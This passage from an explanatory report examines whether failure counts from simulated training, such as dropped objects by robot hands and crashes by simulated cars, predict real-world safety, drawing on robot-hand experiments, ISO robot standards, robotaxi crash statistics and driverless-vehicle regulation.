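The policy broke the limit on five of six robot tasks without the margin, but met all six limits with it, as well as the limits on two highway tasks. However, a margin that was too large made the policy overcautious.

Chirra and colleagues' method did poorly in the later comparison, which used a stricter limit and probably coarser labels than their own tests. In their tests on a similar task, with a limit of 40 and a label for every time step, the method's return was 24.65, close to that of the best run with the true cost.

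Both studies are motivated by harms that people recognise but nobody can write down as a rule, yet their robot and driving tasks do not test this situation. Chirra and colleagues generated their feedback with a script that had access to the true cost. Li, Ruan and Geng assume that feedback contains no errors or inconsistencies. These experiments show that a learner can recover a known rule from limited feedback, which is necessary but much easier than learning from people who disagree.

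Other researchers use different kinds of information. *TraCeS* (2025) learns which time steps broke a constraint from a single label for each episode. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) learns from examples of safe behaviour, and its costs were 30% to 92% lower than those of a method with no constraint. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that people can judge safety separately from performance, and learns from preferences that mix several goals.

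### When a crude count is enough

Despite these omissions, a crude count has advantages. Counting dropped pens takes almost no extra computing, and two people who watch the same run will agree on the number. They might disagree about how many light touches are as bad as one hard touch, or about whose opinions should determine a learned cost.

More refined measures can also be harder to compare. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* defines violation rate as the share of training episodes that exceed the cost limit. *CSPO* (2026) defines violation frequency as the share of training rounds in which the average cost per episode exceeds the limit, leaving out the first 30% of training. If the limit is 10 and episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 15, the violation rate is 50%, but the violation frequency is 0% because every round averages about 7.5.

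A failure count is enough to compare two methods on the same task when failures are common and similar, as with dropped pens. It's also a good quick check on whether a change to a training method has made things worse. It isn't enough when one failure can be far more harmful than another, as in driving, or for deciding whether a finished policy is safe enough to use.

If researchers save the forces, speeds and distances at every step, they can report a simple count and anyone can calculate more detailed measures later. *SafeVLA-Bench* calculated how long each violation lasted from saved records of episodes it had already run.

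## Do fewer simulated failures make a real robot hand safer?

Real robot hands drop objects, as simulated ones do, but they also wear out, break and miss commands. The simulated tasks leave out most of these additional problems, so a policy with few simulated failures can still damage a physical hand.

### What goes wrong on physical hands

Some of the most detailed records come from OpenAI, which trained policies in simulation for a physical Shadow Dexterous Hand, the model that the pen task imitates. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) had the hand turn a block in its palm to a series of target orientations. It most often failed by dropping the block while the wrist tilted down. The joint that moves the hand up and down was also the part that broke most often, probably because it carries the most weight. Breakages interrupted the work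 so much that the team had to collect its results at different times, and repairs slightly changed the hand in between.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) made the same hand more durable. Widening a pulley in the wrist made its tendon last more than three times as long, and better tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. The team also set each motor's maximum torque manually, which prevented more breakages than its automated methods did. Longer-lasting tendons don't change a count of simulated drops, because simulated tendons don't wear out.

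Newer hands have similar problems. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) describes a LEAP Hand (a research hand) that often missed commands and failed to report its joint positions. Its joints overshot their targets, its structure bent under load, and its fingers gradually loosened. In response, the researchers restricted the range of several joints and lowered the speed limit. These restrictions are a real-world version of the forefinger rule in the simulated throwing tasks, but the researchers imposed them directly instead of penalizing the learner for violations.

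A fault in a single joint can also cause many more failures. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) presents a grasping policy for many combinations of arm and hand. When the researchers held one joint's target at zero, the success rate on familiar combinations fell from 89.0% to 81.7%, so failures rose by about two thirds. Training with such faults reduced the drop from 7.3 to 5.1 percentage points, but it lowered success on unfamiliar combinations to 34.8%. The original policy did much better on those combinations, even with a faulty joint.

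Tests on physical hands often don't record the failures that simulators count. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) presents a method that helps a hand keep rotating an object when a joint develops a fault. The method raised the success rate in simulation. The researchers also ran it on a physical hand, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure contact force, record drops or evaluate task success there.

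### Why contact is hard to simulate

A small error in friction can decide whether a hand drops an object. If two fingers squeeze a pen from opposite sides, friction holds it up only when

$$2\mu F \ge mg ,$$

where $F$ is the force from each finger, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $m$ is the pen's mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose that the pen weighs 100 grams and the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.5. Each finger then has to press with about 1 newton. If the real friction is 30% lower, each has to press with 1.4. A policy that has learned to press with 1.2 newtons never drops the pen in the simulator and always drops it in reality.

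Real fingertips are also soft and deform around an object, but the simulator that Andrychowicz and colleagues used treated them as rigid and turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons. The simulated hand lacked some details, such as a screw hole that sometimes caught the edge of an object on the physical hand.

Delays matter because objects fall quickly. The policy sent new commands about 12 times a second. A pen that slips free falls about 3 centimetres between commands, and about 14 centimetres if the hand misses one.

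Touch is hard to simulate too. The hand's fingertip sensors measure fluid pressure, which also varies with temperature and the weather. The team therefore did not give these readings to the policy, so it had little direct information about how hard the hand was squeezing.

The remedy in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* was *domain randomisation*, which means training in many slightly different simulators so the policy can't rely on the details of any one. The simulators varied friction by up to 30% in each direction and the object's weight by up to 50%, and they added delays, sensor errors and small random pushes. With all these variations, the physical hand managed a median of 13 rotations in a row. Without the variations in physical properties such as friction and weight, the median was 2, and with no variations at all it was 0.

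### Do simulated scores carry over?

The argument from a low training count to a safer hand depends on four claims:

- A method with few drops in training produces a policy that seldom drops things in the simulator.
- A policy that seldom drops things in the simulator seldom drops them on a real hand.
- A real hand that drops less does less damage.
- A hand that does less damage is also less dangerous to people.

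The comparisons by Eckel and colleagues support the first claim only loosely, and none of them involved robot hands. OpenAI's experiments give better evidence on the second claim because they tested the same policies in simulation and on hardware. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long to reach a target, or completed 50 rotations. In 2018, the policy averaged 43.4 rotations in simulation and 18.8 on the real hand. If the chance of failure was the same at every rotation, it failed about once every 175 rotations in simulation and once every 22 on the real hand, an eightfold difference. With an eight-sided prism instead of a block, the average was 29.0 rotations in simulation and 7.8 on the real hand.

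A gap like this wouldn't affect the choice between policies if they all got worse by the same proportion. Akkaya and colleagues tested seven policies on the block task, with 500 trials each in simulation and 10 on the real hand. Five used *automatic domain randomisation*, which starts with a single simulated hand and widens the range of variation whenever the policy does well enough. The ± figures are standard errors.

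| Policy | Rotations in simulation | Rotations on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, small range | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| 2018 policy, retested | 33.8 ± 0.9 | 4.0 ± 1.7 |
| Automatic, medium range | 34.4 ± 0.9 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| Automatic, large range | 40.5 ± 0.7 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Range fixed by hand | 42.5 ± 0.7 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| Automatic, very large range | 45.0 ± 0.6 | 16.0 ± 4.0 |
| Automatic, largest range | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

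The simulated scores ranked the policies in much the same order as the scores on the real hand, with a rank correlation of 0.75. But the policy with a hand-picked range came third in simulation and second to last on the real hand, where it averaged 2.7 rotations, compared with 13.3 for a policy with a slightly lower simulated score.

A likely reason is that the simulated test used the same range of variation as that policy's training, while the automatic policies had trained on different ranges. Every training failure count likewise comes from the simulator in which the learner trains.

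Failure rates measured on a real hand have limits too, because they can go out of date. The retested policy averaged 18.8 rotations in 2018 but only 4.0 a year later. Akkaya and colleagues think this was because both the physical setup and the simulation had changed.

The training method with fewer total failures may even work worse on a real hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues' simulated hand needed about 3 years of practice to learn the task without randomisation and about 100 years to reach the same performance with it. They don't report how many times the hand dropped the block, but there were probably many more drops with randomisation, because the hand practised over 30 times as long. Yet only the version trained with randomisation worked on the real hand, where the other version had a median of 0 rotations.

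Some evidence supports the second claim. Chuang and colleagues' correcting filter reduced drops both in simulation and on a physical hand, though not by the same proportion. But they compared finished policies, so the result supports testing such policies in simulation and provides little evidence about counting failures during training.

### Learning on the hand itself

Learning on a real hand avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but every failure takes time and wears the hand. If a person needs 30 seconds to pick up a dropped pen and put it back in the palm, recovering from the 6,667 drops in one of CPO's simulated training runs would take about 56 hours, not counting repairs. The 100 years of practice that OpenAI's hand needed would take 100 physical hands a year.

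This is why teams that trained hands directly on hardware before 2018 used very few trials. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that such training worked only for simple policies, which didn't produce sophisticated behaviour. Even testing takes considerable resources, so Akkaya and colleagues ran only ten real trials per policy, which is far too few to measure a low drop rate.

People who train or correct robots on hardware usually step in before something breaks, so they have to count interventions as well as failures. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of several collections of robot failures, including AgiBot World 2026 RL, which comes from real robots and contains 1,369 failed attempts and 10,684 stretches in which a person took control. These figures describe a published dataset, not the total harm of one training run, so they aren't directly comparable with thousands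 of dropped pens, but they show how much a count of failures alone could omit.

Suppose one laboratory lets its robot hand drop 200 glasses, while people at another grab the glass 190 times and let the hand drop 10. The second laboratory has broken far fewer glasses, but its policy may be no better. To compare the policies, a reader would need to know how many times people intervened and have some idea of how cautious they were.

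In *FailPoint-X*, a person made 2,823 attempts to rescue the task in a simulator, starting from moments when a policy was about to fail. This took 14.0 hours of active control, plus 5.4 hours of marking where the failures began.

The results show that one kind of failure can fall while another rises. After extra training to copy the successful rescues, a policy recovered from failures 29.4 percentage points more often than one given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. But its success rate when starting tasks normally was 30.0 points lower than before the extra training.

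### What safety standards measure

Engineers who install robots in factories already assess safety in a very different way from counting drops. ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot. Its second part, revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers the whole *application*, including the tool or hand at the end of the arm, the objects it handles, the program and the surrounding machinery.

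Assessing the whole application matters because the same robot can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. ISO gives the example of a robot handling a small, hot metal bolt, which can burn someone, or a large box of paper tissues, which is harmless. By this reasoning, a policy can't make a robot hand safe in general, because the danger also depends on what the hand is holding.

The assessment starts with *hazards*, or possible sources of harm, such as a finger that could trap a worker's hand. For each hazard, engineers consider how likely it is to injure someone and the *severity* of the injury. The likelihood depends partly on *exposure*, which is how often and for how long people are within reach. A hand that drops a part every hour inside a locked cage may pose less risk than one that drops a part every week above someone's foot.

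IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, lists three forms of protection in the standard for people working within reach of a moving robot. A person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can slow down or stop as someone approaches, or engineers can limit its power and force so that a collision doesn't injure anyone. The third method relies on limits for the force and pressure on the human body, as SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains. These rules were in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, until ISO moved most of them into ISO 10218-2.

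Force and pressure need separate limits because a sharp edge concentrates force on a small area. A force of 50 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of skin produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre, but the same force from the edge of a metal fingertip, over half a square centimetre, produces 100. The standard also distinguishes a brief blow, after which the person can move away, from a contact that traps part of the body. A separate document, ISO (2023), describes how to measure these forces and pressures with sensors.

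The table matches the simulated rules for robot hands with the closest things in the standard.

| Simulated rule | Closest quantity in the standard | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The pen falls below 7.5 cm | Hazards of the object being handled | The object's weight, temperature and contents, and who is nearby |
| The forefinger leaves its permitted range | Limits on the robot's motion | Any link between the angle and an injury |
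| A ball hits a wall, a hand touches a bottle or a broom moves a chair | Contact between the robot and a person | A person |
| Blocks move more than 0.01 cm | None | Any harm to people |
| Finger joints exert excessive force | Contact force and pressure on the body | Where the force acts, and over how large an area |
| Average cost per episode | Risk | Severity and exposure |

The closest match is the rule on excessive force, the only rule that Geng and colleagues published without a threshold. Their simulator could support a better rule. It already reports the force at each fingertip at every step, so researchers could record the highest force in each episode with little extra work. Pressure would be harder to record because it depends on the area of contact, which a simulator with rigid fingers can't calculate realistically.

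The standard also covers emergency stops, the distance between a robot and a person, and what happens when a component malfunctions or the power fails. The tasks include none of these.

The standard does not cover household products, medical uses, or service robots in places open to the public, so it does not apply to a hand that sweeps a living room, as in the Clean House task. The old specification for collaborative robots had a similar restriction, although ISO (2016) noted that its safety principles could be useful for other robots.

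### Does a hand that drops less do less harm?

The third claim, that fewer drops mean less damage, depends on how the policy avoids dropping things. The easiest way may be to squeeze harder. Suppose two policies each move 1,000 eggs. One has a light grip, drops 20 eggs and crushes 5. The other has a firm grip, drops 8 and crushes 25. If every dropped egg breaks, the second policy breaks 33 eggs and the first breaks 25, even though the second drops fewer than half as many. The firm grip would score better on the pen task, which has no penalty for squeezing.

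A firm grip may also wear out the hand sooner, since it puts more load on the tendons and motors. A researcher could check for this trade-off by recording forces and time between repairs as well as drops.

The claim is more convincing when a drop is by far the worst thing that can happen. If a laboratory robot moves sealed glass vials that are hard to crush, a policy with fewer real drops will break fewer vials. A simulated drop count then measures the right kind of harm, and the remaining doubt is whether fewer drops in simulation mean fewer drops by the real hand.

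The fourth claim has the least support. Whether a hand injures someone depends on its speed, its shape, how hard it pushes and whether anyone is in its way. Two policies could have the same drop count even if one prevents drops with quick corrections that make the fingers more dangerous to someone reaching in, and the other by moving slowly, which makes the hand safer.

Engineers can provide this kind of safety without relying on the policy. They can cap the motors' torque, as OpenAI did to protect its hand, or stop the robot when a person comes too close. These measures still work when the policy behaves badly, whereas a low failure rate in training gives no protection in situations the training didn't include.

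### What a 96% success rate leaves open

Tests in working factories avoid the problem of simulation, but their results can be just as hard to interpret. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins and arranged them on trays in the order needed for each car, succeeding 96% of the time.

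This is an impressive result for robots on active production lines. A few months earlier, the results of DeepMind's previous model with five-fingered hands varied much more between tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that it succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. Good performance at one job is therefore weak evidence of good performance at another, even with the same hand.

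In the 96% success rate, leaving a bracket in the bin, putting it in the wrong slot and throwing it at a worker would each count as one failure. The robot could correct its own mistakes, so an attempt counted as a success might include a bracket that the robot dropped and picked up again.

The figure's meaning also depends on what counts as one attempt. If the robot places 96% of brackets correctly and a tray holds ten, only about 66% of trays will have no errors. To complete 96% of trays without an error, it would have to place about 99.6% of brackets correctly. More attempts also make the estimate more precise. A 96% success rate in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 90% to 98%, while in 10,000 attempts the range is about 95.6% to 96.4%.

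*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers supplement the success rate by keeping aborted attempts in the record, reporting human assistance separately, and measuring how many acceptable results a robot produces per scheduled hour, including time spent stopped or recovering. These measures would expose a robot that rarely fails because people keep rescuing it, but they still wouldn't measure injuries or contact forces.

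DeepMind published separate safety figures. In its own evaluations, the share of tasks the robot completed safely rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby, according to Infobae. These figures are more relevant to injury than the 96%, but they are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If 43% is a relative increase, safe completion near people could have risen from 60% to 86%, or from 20% to 29%.

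## Do fewer simulated crashes make a real car safer?

There is little evidence that a lower crash rate in simulation leads to a lower one on real roads. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, so researchers can measure how often they crash instead of estimating it from a simulator. The best-documented fleet crashes much less often than human drivers, while simulated cars in published research crash far more often than either.

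### How often driverless taxis crash

The usual measure is the number of crashes per million miles, calculated separately for each level of severity. Waymo, a robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates per million miles next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
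|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These rates include crashes that were another driver's fault. Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, whereas average human drivers would have been in about 1,020. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers.

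The advantage depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where 404 were expected, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, where 169 were expected. This makes sense, because a careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car in front. A peer-reviewed paper summarised by Waymo had found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections over 56.7 million miles, and the reduction is still 96% at almost five times that distance.

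Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the crash reports that companies sent to federal regulators from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. For crashes with injuries, it was 81% lower.

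Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the streets where they operate, but they don't show how the cars would do elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

Other companies' records are harder to assess. US regulators require them to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers the figures needed to calculate a crash rate.

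Tesla has since published some figures of its own. *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven 5 million kilometres (3.11 million miles) with no injuries and no airbag deployments. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over that distance. If nine is the correct expected number, the chance of having none by luck is $e^{-9}$, about 1 in 8,000.

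More seriously, the driving may not have been comparable. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that the mileage excludes trips with a safety monitor on board and that the driverless cars keep to low-speed streets and parking lots. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph in the 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported to regulators.

### Which human drivers to compare with

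The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate it uses for human drivers to compensate. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the rate before the correction was about 2.56 per million miles. Compared with that uncorrected rate, Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, instead of 82% fewer with the correction.

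Location can affect estimates of human crash rates more than correcting for unreported crashes does. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes raises it only to 1.87. In Phoenix, the two estimates are nearly equal after the same correction, at 1.96 and 1.95.

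The San Francisco gap probably arises because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Dense neighbourhoods generally have more crashes. Waymo's method comes closer to estimating how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets, though it relies more on modelling. With this method, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the figures from Teoh and colleagues give 76% fewer.

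The reduction in San Francisco was only 35% for all crashes worth reporting to the police. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this may reflect inconsistent reporting. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because Teoh and colleagues compared their own judgement of what people would report with what people did report.

Another common mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the crashed-vehicle rate of 3.3.

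Counting crashes instead of crashed cars may have affected a widely reported claim about Tesla. Fortune (2026) compared 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles with two human benchmarks, and found that the robotaxis crashed four times as often by one and eight times as often by the other. The second benchmark, one crash per 500,000 miles, is close to the national rate for crashes rather than crashed cars. At 3.3 crashed cars per million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.6 crashes over the same distance, so Tesla's 14 would be about five times as many. Even that ratio may be too high, because companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report minor crashes.

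Companies can also choose benchmarks that favour them. In a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators accuse Tesla of doing this for its supervised driving system, which requires a human driver to stay alert. According to the letter, Tesla compared its airbag crashes with federal figures for a broader category, crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. The senators also say it compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older.

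The average driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues say that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't make a driverless car "safe". Crash rates leave out other dangerous behaviour. The senators want companies to report when their cars block emergency vehicles, break traffic laws or stop without warning.

### From a simulator score to crashes per mile

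In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) report some of the lowest collision rates for simulated cars trained by reinforcement learning. They recreated recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In each scene, up to 64 road users followed copies of the same policy, a method called *self-play*. Each road user had nine seconds to reach the place where its recorded counterpart had ended up.

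After a day of training on one graphics processor, 0.44% of the simulated cars collided with something in scenes not used in training. Excluding cars that started almost at their destination, the figure was 0.5%.

Converting this to a distance requires the average length of a trip. If the routes were about as long as the 130-metre average in the Waymo scenes that Keswani and Bhattacharyya used, the distance per collision was

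$$\frac{0.13\ \text{km}}{0.005}=26\ \text{km},$$

or about 16 miles. This is probably generous. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate one crash every 30 minutes, and covering 26 kilometres in that time would mean averaging 52 km/h. At a more typical city speed of 25 km/h, the cars would crash about every 12 kilometres.

The table gives the more generous estimate in the same unit as the real-world figures. The rate for San Francisco's ride-hail drivers comes from a 2023 study, cited by Cornelisse and colleagues, that found one crash per 24,800 kilometres.

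| Driver | What counts | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cars | Any contact | About 62,000 |
| Human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco | Crashes recorded in the 2023 study | 65 |
| Waymo's driverless cars, 2021–2024 | Collisions of any severity in federal reports | 7.4 |
| Human drivers in the same places and years | Crashes that police recorded | 4.1 |
| Waymo's driverless cars, 2021–2024 | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 1.3 |

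The simulated cars therefore crashed about 950 times as often as the ride-hail drivers and 15,000 times as often as the police records suggest human drivers do. To match the ride-hail drivers on trips of 130 metres, they would have to reduce their collisions from one in 200 trips to one in about 190,000.

### Why the comparison is only rough

The simulator counts a collision whenever the rectangular outlines of two road users touch, however gently. In 41% of Waymo's reported real-world collisions, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 17% of the driverless Waymo collisions in their sample were worth reporting to the police. If the same share of simulated collisions were worth reporting, there would still be about 10,700 per million miles, 2,600 times the human rate. Minor contacts therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

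The simulated test is in some ways harder than ordinary driving. About 69% of the Waymo scenes that Keswani and Bhattacharyya sampled included an intersection, whereas a real trip also includes long, easy stretches. The nine-second limit can also lead a car to squeeze through a gap when a human driver would wait.

Other features make the simulation easier than real driving. The simulated scenes had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and the policy received the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. A real car must estimate these from cameras and other sensors, sometimes in rain or darkness. The other simulated cars could react, unlike traffic replayed from a recording, but the same policy drove every car. A car that has learned to cooperate with copies of itself may misjudge a human driver who behaves differently.

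The simulator can also produce false failures. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's results include an "Expert" entry, presumably the recorded human driving, which left the road in 2% of the Waymo scenes. With an average route of 130 metres, that is once every 6.5 kilometres. The real drivers almost certainly didn't do this, so the likely cause is an error in the maps or recorded positions. Errors like these may also be counted as failures by the simulated policies, so their true failure rates could be lower than their scores suggest.

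Cornelisse and colleagues designed the simulated cars to be the surrounding traffic in tests of other driving systems, not to control real vehicles. The results are very good for that purpose, given that the best imitation-based traffic models in a 2024 competition collided in 5–6% of scenes.

Newer scores can't be compared directly with these. The best policy in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's December 2025 tests left the road in 9% of the Waymo scenes, or about once every 1.4 kilometres, but it relied on simulated distance readings. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests simulated traffic around a self-driving car. It counts only collisions that are the surrounding vehicle's fault, and it counts each pair of vehicles once, even if they touch repeatedly. A lower count could therefore come from the stricter definition instead of better driving.

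### Does better simulated driving carry over?

Li and colleagues trained driving policies on increasing numbers of MetaDrive's randomly generated maps, then tested them on 100 scenes that Waymo had recorded on real roads. Training on more generated maps improved driving on other generated maps, but not on the recorded scenes.

They then trained policies on 100 scenes each, with the share of recorded scenes ranging from none to all. The car reached its destination in the recorded test scenes more often as that share grew. The kind of road seems to have mattered more than the number, at least for these policies. Generated maps may lack the awkward layouts of real streets, so adding more of them doesn't help.

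However, the "real" test also took place inside MetaDrive. The roads and traffic came from recordings, but the physics and sensor readings were simulated. The experiment therefore covers only part of the sim-to-real gap. A real car would also have to deal with worn brakes, wet roads and dirty cameras.

*Sim2Val* (2025) compares simulation with real driving more directly, using tests of a self-driving car on public roads with events such as stops, curves and intersections. For each event, the simulator replayed the first two seconds of the recording, then let the driving policy control the car for eight seconds. Measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how far it was from the nearest road user correlated strongly between the simulation and the road.

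A correlation like this can make real tests more informative. Suppose $n$ real drives give an average result $\bar F_n$. A researcher simulates the same $n$ drives, with an average of $\bar G_n$, and then many more, with an average of $\bar G_N$. The improved estimate is

$$\hat F=\bar F_n-\beta\,(\bar G_n-\bar G_N),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. For example, suppose the average distance to the nearest car was 12 metres in 100 real drives, 11 metres in simulations of the same drives, and 10 metres in 10,000 simulated drives. The 100 real drives were apparently a little easier than usual. If $\beta$ is 1, the estimate falls from 12 metres to 11. If the squared correlation between simulation and reality is 0.5, this method can make 100 real drives about as informative as 200.

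Checking a simulator against real drives works well for distances, because every drive provides one. It's much harder for crashes, since a few hundred real drives will probably contain none. A simulator that gets ordinary distances right could still be wrong about the rare moments that lead to a crash.

Simulated crash rates can match real ones under some conditions. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) models the random variation in how people and automated systems drive. Its simulations, which start from recorded traffic, reproduced real crash rates for both groups, including the lower rate for automated vehicles. About 80% of the simulated crashes were rear-end impacts. The match is more impressive because the researchers didn't adjust the model to fit the crash statistics.

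But this result concerns the average behaviour of large groups of vehicles, so it doesn't show that a policy with fewer simulated crashes than its predecessor will also have fewer on the road. Testing that would require measuring the simulated and real crash rates of several driving systems, much as OpenAI compared seven policies on a robot hand. That would be difficult with cars because the worse systems would have to drive millions of miles on public roads.

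### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The rule for test episodes without failures also applies to miles without crashes. If human drivers have $\lambda$ crashes per mile, a car must drive about $3/\lambda$ miles without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its crash rate is lower.

Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND made this calculation for deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate from crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

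Less severe crashes are more common, so measuring their rates takes much less driving. The table uses Waymo's human benchmarks for crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. The rate for fatal crashes comes from Teoh and colleagues, who counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the areas they studied.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
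|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because there were enough injury crashes to compare.

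A single death in the test would raise RAND's 275 million miles to about 435 million. A car with a death rate only 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show the difference with 95% confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the driving software stays the same, but companies update it, and a new version could be worse in rare situations. Strictly speaking, the count of clean miles should restart after each update. Most of the old evidence probably still applies after a small update, but it's hard to say how much.

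Developers can't rely on road tests alone, because they would have to expose the public to an unproven car for hundreds of millions of miles to prove it was safe enough for public roads. Simulation lets a company test a new version before release and repeat rare situations as often as it likes. Waymo's published crash rates are a way to check, after release, whether its process for approving new versions worked.

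### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation centres on a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

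GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists virtual, closed-track and real-road tests as sources of evidence. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars in service. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and this monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark. No particular simulated crash rate is therefore enough to get a car approved.

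UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers' virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and that manufacturers need audited safety management systems covering the whole life of the driving system. One way to check a simulator would be to brake a real car hard on a wet track and compare its stopping distance with the simulator's prediction. If the real car takes 30 metres to stop and the simulated one takes 24, the simulator will miss some crashes. Neither MetaDrive's standard tasks nor the self-play experiment included a check like this against a physical car.

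According to the law firm Sidley (2026), the UN's global technical regulation takes effect in each country, including the United States, only through that country's own rule-making process. The main US federal source of safety data is the crash-reporting order, which NHTSA describes as an early warning system for defects. The order doesn't require mileage to be reported, so regulators can't use it alone to calculate crash rates.

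The European Union also caps new registrations of driverless cars at 1,500 per model each year, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*. If each car drove 40,000 miles a year, the 1,500 cars would cover 60 million miles. That would be enough to compare their injury crash rate with that of human drivers, but not their death rate. The cap limits the harm from a bad system while evidence builds up.

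### Which crashes a regulator could use

The total crash count from simulated training would be almost useless to a regulator, since most of the crashes come from early policies that will never control a real car. A rule that rewarded low counts could make cars worse, because the easiest way to reduce the count is to train on easy roads. In Li and colleagues' mixing experiment, policies trained on a larger share of recorded scenes had a lower success rate in training, because those scenes were harder, but a higher one in the test on recorded scenes.

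Counts of crashes by the finished policy in simulated tests are much more useful. They could form part of a safety case if the manufacturer tests the exact version it plans to release, chooses the scenarios before seeing the results, and shows that the simulator is accurate enough. The manufacturer would also need to report the severity of each crash and the distance driven, so that regulators could compare the results with real crash rates.

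Unlike simulated crashes, crashes during development on public roads can injure people. The federal reports include some of them. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly worth reporting to the police, 25 happened while a person was supervising the car's automation.

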